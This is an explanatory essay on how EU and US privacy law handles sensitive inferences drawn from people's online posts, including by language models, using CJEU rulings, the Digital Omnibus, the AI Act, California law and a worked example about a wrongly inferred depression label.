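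The Court held that publishing the partner's name was processing of sensitive data, although the GDPR's wording offered an argument against this. The GDPR covers data "revealing" some traits, which plainly allows for deduction, but data "concerning" sexual orientation, which suggests a more direct link. According to a summary by Wiggin, another law firm, the Court rejected the distinction because it would protect some sensitive traits less than others. The GDPR's definition of health data, which uses the word "reveal", and its aim of a high level of protection also supported the Court's conclusion.

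The Court went further in *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Germany's competition authority had objected to Facebook combining its users' accounts with records of their visits to other websites and apps, which might include a dating app for gay people or a political party's site. The Court held that such records fall under Article 9 if they can reveal a sensitive trait. It added that the ban applies whether or not the company was looking for that information, and whether or not the information is correct, so a company can't defend a guess about someone's health on the grounds that it was wrong.

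The law also covers uncertain inferences. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data about the customer even though the medicine may be for someone else.

These rulings set no obvious limit on which data count as sensitive. If data are sensitive whenever someone could infer a sensitive trait from them, almost any long posting history qualifies. GPT-4o, for example, could often infer Debate.org users' political party from debates that were not filed under politics. Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that inference makes the whole category of sensitive data unworkable, and that the law should regulate harm and risk instead.

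Athanasios Rantos, the Advocate General who advised the Court in the Facebook case, had written that it might be worth separating data that are sensitive at first sight from data that become sensitive only through aggregation. The Court neither adopted nor rejected this possible limit, according to Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023). Rantos also doubted that one can always separate an interest in a subject from membership of the group concerned, as JD Supra reports. Someone who reads about depression may be a patient, a parent or a student, and a company that records only an "interest in depression" may still be handling health data.

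The limit matters most for companies that only store posts. A company that records "probably depressed" beside someone's name has already made the inference, and would find it hard to argue that the label does not concern health.

### Posts that people made public

One exception in Article 9 covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Most of the posts used in this field are public, so the exception might seem to permit almost everything.

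The Court reads the exception narrowly. Visiting a website does not make anything public. Entering information or clicking a "Like" button does so only if the person has explicitly chosen beforehand, through their settings, to show it to an unlimited number of people, as FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* records. (FRA is the EU's agency for fundamental rights.)

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, tested the exception further. He had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and Meta was showing him advertisements aimed at gay men. In its 2024 judgment in *Schrems/Meta*, the Court accepted that his remark may have made his orientation public, but held that this did not allow Meta to collect other data about it from outside websites and apps and analyse them for advertising. Rantos (2024) had advised much the same in *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland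 Limited*.

Neither judgment concerned a guess from a person's public posts. A company could still rely on *OT* to argue that someone whose posts about insomnia and crying indirectly reveal depression has made the depression public too. This argument probably fails, because the Court asks whether the person meant to make the information public, and someone who complains about sleeping badly has made only the bad sleep public. It also fails if the guess is wrong, because the person had no depression to disclose.

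The exception also lifts only the Article 9 ban. Even if a writer had announced a diagnosis, the company would still need a lawful basis under Article 6 to process the writer's data.

### Whether a wrong guess can be corrected

Article 16 gives people the right to correct inaccurate personal data. This right is simple to apply to a misspelled name, but two CJEU rulings make it less certain for a judgment about a person.

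In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal notes explaining the decisions on their applications. The Court held that the facts about them in the notes were personal data but the legal analysis was not. An applicant could check the facts for accuracy but had to contest the analysis on appeal.

In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam asked to see his script. The EU Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, because "any information" in the legal definition includes opinions if they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect. On this reasoning, a model's guess about a user is personal data, since it is about that user and is meant to influence how someone treats them.

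But *Nowak* gave candidates little power to change an examiner's opinion. They can't correct wrong answers afterwards, because the script is an accurate record of what they knew on the day. They can ask for a correction if someone mixed up the scripts or the comments misreport the examiner's view.

A company could defend a wrong guess about a user by arguing that it recorded only an estimate. Listing a user as "depressed" is false if the user is not, but listing "80% probability of depression, as estimated by the model" would still accurately report the model's output. European data protection authorities discuss a similar case in their 2018 guidelines on profiling, in which a doctor's software puts a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease and the patient never develops it. The authorities consider the profile not necessarily inaccurate, but say the patient may add a statement to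 the record, for example about more advanced tests.

This defence should not always succeed. If a company estimates that a user has an 80% chance of being depressed, but only 14% of the people given that estimate are depressed, the estimate is wrong and the user could challenge it on that ground. The user would struggle to prove this, however, because the company holds the error rates.

Rules on automated decisions may help when someone acts on an inferred attribute. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency makes such a decision when it calculates a score on which lenders rely heavily. A company that sold personality scores to employers could also be making such decisions if the employers largely followed the scores. When such a decision is permitted, the person affected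 can generally demand that a human review it.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would change several of these rules. It would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for a company unable to identify the person. An earlier leaked draft would have limited Article 9 largely to data that reveal a trait directly, which would have reversed *OT*, but the Commission dropped that change before publication.

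The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Commission had also wanted to make automated decisions easier under Article 22, but the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

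None of this is law yet. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

Two of the remaining changes concern AI. One is a new exception for sensitive data that end up in AI systems by accident. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), limits the exception to "incidental and residual" data and excludes cases where the company needs the sensitive data for its purpose, such as software built to detect depression.

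The other, Article 88bis, would let companies develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interests, so they would not need consent (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Schrems's organization noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) that AI companies' interests would then generally override people's rights. Rudl calls the legal basis shaky but notes that the right to object would remain.

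Even on noyb's reading, the article provides only a legal basis under Article 6, so a deliberate guess about health or politics would still need an exception under Article 9. The change could matter much more for guesses about income, age or personality, because the balance of interests is often the main obstacle there and almost any company making such guesses can now say it is operating AI.

### What the AI Act covers

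Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that categorize individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not appear to cover the same inferences when they are drawn only from what a person writes.

Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a way of walking. In discussing emotion recognition, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the way someone types as biometric, but not the content of what they write. This suggests that writing style is not biometric, though one could argue that it is, because writing is also behaviour. The guidelines do not bind courts, but a guess based on topic or world knowledge, such as one drawn from the phrase "hook turn", is clearly outside the ban. Health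 is not among the attributes the ban lists, so a guess about depression would not be covered even if it were based on a photograph.

Other parts of the Act depend on how someone uses the guess:

- The ban on social scoring covers scores based on "known, inferred or predicted" personal characteristics if they lead to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting.
- Another ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm.
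- Systems that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness, price health insurance or assess visa applicants are generally "high-risk" if they profile people. Their makers must test accuracy, keep records and allow human oversight.

The third group of rules would do most to expose bad guesses, because it requires evidence of accuracy before anyone uses the system. Lawmakers have delayed these rules, which now apply to these uses from December 2027. The part of the Omnibus that postponed the AI Act's deadlines has been in force since July 2026, as Cornelißen notes.

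### California and the rest of the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about twenty states have their own. California's Consumer Privacy Act is unusually clear about inferences. Its definition of personal information includes those drawn to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour, attitudes or abilities. The Act applies to companies that handle Californians' data and exceed certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $26.6 million.

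In March 2022, Attorney General Rob Bonta concluded in an opinion that people can see the inferences a company has made about them, even if the company produced them itself and never sold them. The company may keep its algorithm secret, but not the inferences. Such opinions carry weight with courts but do not bind them.

The law excludes "publicly available" information, which at the time of the opinion meant government records. Bonta reasoned that an inference from such records could still be personal information, even though the records were not. Since 2023, the exclusion has also covered information that a company reasonably believes the person made available to the general public, which includes most public posts. Bonta's reasoning should also protect a guess based on those posts, because the writer didn't publish the guess. A company could argue that inferences from exempt information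 should be exempt too, and the opinion doesn't settle how a court would rule under the new wording.

People can ask a company to correct inaccurate information from any source, but the ordinary right to deletion covers only what the company collected from them. They may therefore be able to ask a company to correct a wrong guess about them, but not to delete it. A separate law imposes a wider duty to delete on data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with.

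California also lets people limit the use of sensitive information, including information about health. That right does not apply when a company is not trying to infer characteristics about a person. The CJEU, by contrast, considers the company's purpose irrelevant.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act is closer to the European approach. It requires consent for most uses of health data that aren't necessary to provide a service the person requested, and its definition of health data includes health information that an algorithm infers from other data. It too excludes publicly available information.

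Some U.S. federal laws protect people against particular uses of inferred attributes. The Americans with Disabilities Act can protect a job applicant whom an employer wrongly believes to be mentally ill. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that supply reports for hiring, credit or insurance to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and to investigate disputes.

Thomas Robins sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act because Spokeo, a people-search website, had described him as a wealthy, married father with a graduate degree. He said all of it was false. In 2016, the Supreme Court held that he could not sue over a violation of the Act without a concrete injury, and sent the case back. An appeals court then found that he had alleged such an injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people whose files contained a damaging error could not sue for damages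 if the company had never sent the file to anyone.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects the data people provide much better than the conclusions companies draw from that data. They based this partly on the EU Court of Justice's rulings in *YS* and *Nowak*, which leave people with little control over how others assess them.

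They proposed a new right for "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify, but that companies use for important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to justify three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

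People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

The third requirement would address many of the failures in this field if regulators asked for the right figures. In Ernala and colleagues' study, the classifier that scored best on its own data did worst on confirmed patients, and a company could truthfully report only the first result. A useful rule would require companies to report precision among the kind of people they assess, measured against ground truth that does not come from another reader's guess.

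A company can't show that its guesses about depression are right without learning who is depressed. Proving reliability may therefore require collecting more sensitive data than making the guesses did. An independent test on volunteers would reduce this problem, though volunteers may differ from the people the company profiles.

"Acceptable" is also vague. Wachter and Mittelstadt leave much of its meaning to regulators and each industry, so companies might not know in advance what they are allowed to infer. Companies could also object that justifying their methods would expose trade secrets, a conflict the two researchers discuss. In the United States, a similar right might conflict with the First Amendment, since a conclusion drawn from public posts is arguably speech.

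Some critics of the proposal would say that the GDPR already requires fairness, accuracy and, for risky profiling, an impact assessment. This objection is stronger since *OT* and *Meta Platforms*, which put many of the most intrusive guesses under Article 9. The proposal would now add the most protection for traits outside that list, such as income, reliability and personality. A reliability test would catch many bad guesses about those traits, but it would not help someone who objects to a guess because it is right.

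### One wrong guess under both systems

Suppose a company collects public posts from a parenting forum and uses an LLM to look for signs of depression. Anna, who posts under her own name, often writes that she can't sleep and has no energy. She has a newborn and is not depressed. The company labels her "depressed" and sells the label to advertisers and recruiters. Such errors would be common if few people on the forum were depressed.

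| Question | Anna lives in the EU | Anna lives in California |
|---|---|---|
| May the company make the guess? | Almost certainly not without her explicit consent | Generally yes |
| Does it matter that the guess is wrong? | Not for the ban | Yes, it gives her grounds for correction |
| Can she see the label? | Yes | Probably, on the attorney general's reasoning |
| Can she have it deleted? | Yes, because the company processed it unlawfully | Probably, because the company is a data broker |
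| Can she sue under the privacy law? | Yes, if she suffered damage | No, since private lawsuits cover only data breaches |

In the EU, Anna can demand erasure of the label and complain to a regulator without proving that she is healthy, because the label is health data, she published only that she was tired, and the company doesn't have her consent. The regulator can fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

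Compensation is less certain. Austria's postal service used social and demographic data to estimate people's party preferences. One man, offended by the party it had linked him to, claimed €1,000, although the postal service had not shared the estimate with anyone. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that a breach alone does not entitle a person to compensation, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Anna would have to show actual harm, such as distress or a lost job.

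In California, she would have to argue that the label is false. The company may weigh her correction request against its other evidence and could ask her for documents, so she might have to reveal medical information to remove a false claim about her health. If the company refuses, state regulations let her add a statement of up to 250 words to the record. If a recruiter rejects her because of the label, federal disability law and the Fair Credit Reporting Act may help her more than the state's privacy law.

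Either way, Anna first has to find out that the profile exists. The GDPR requires the company to tell her about it, but a company that ignores Article 9 may well ignore this duty too. Clearview AI, an American company that collected photographs of faces from public websites, received large fines from several European regulators and disputed that the GDPR applied to it. In California, Anna can ask any company what it has inferred about her, but she has to know which one to ask, and she is unlikely to learn that from a job rejection.
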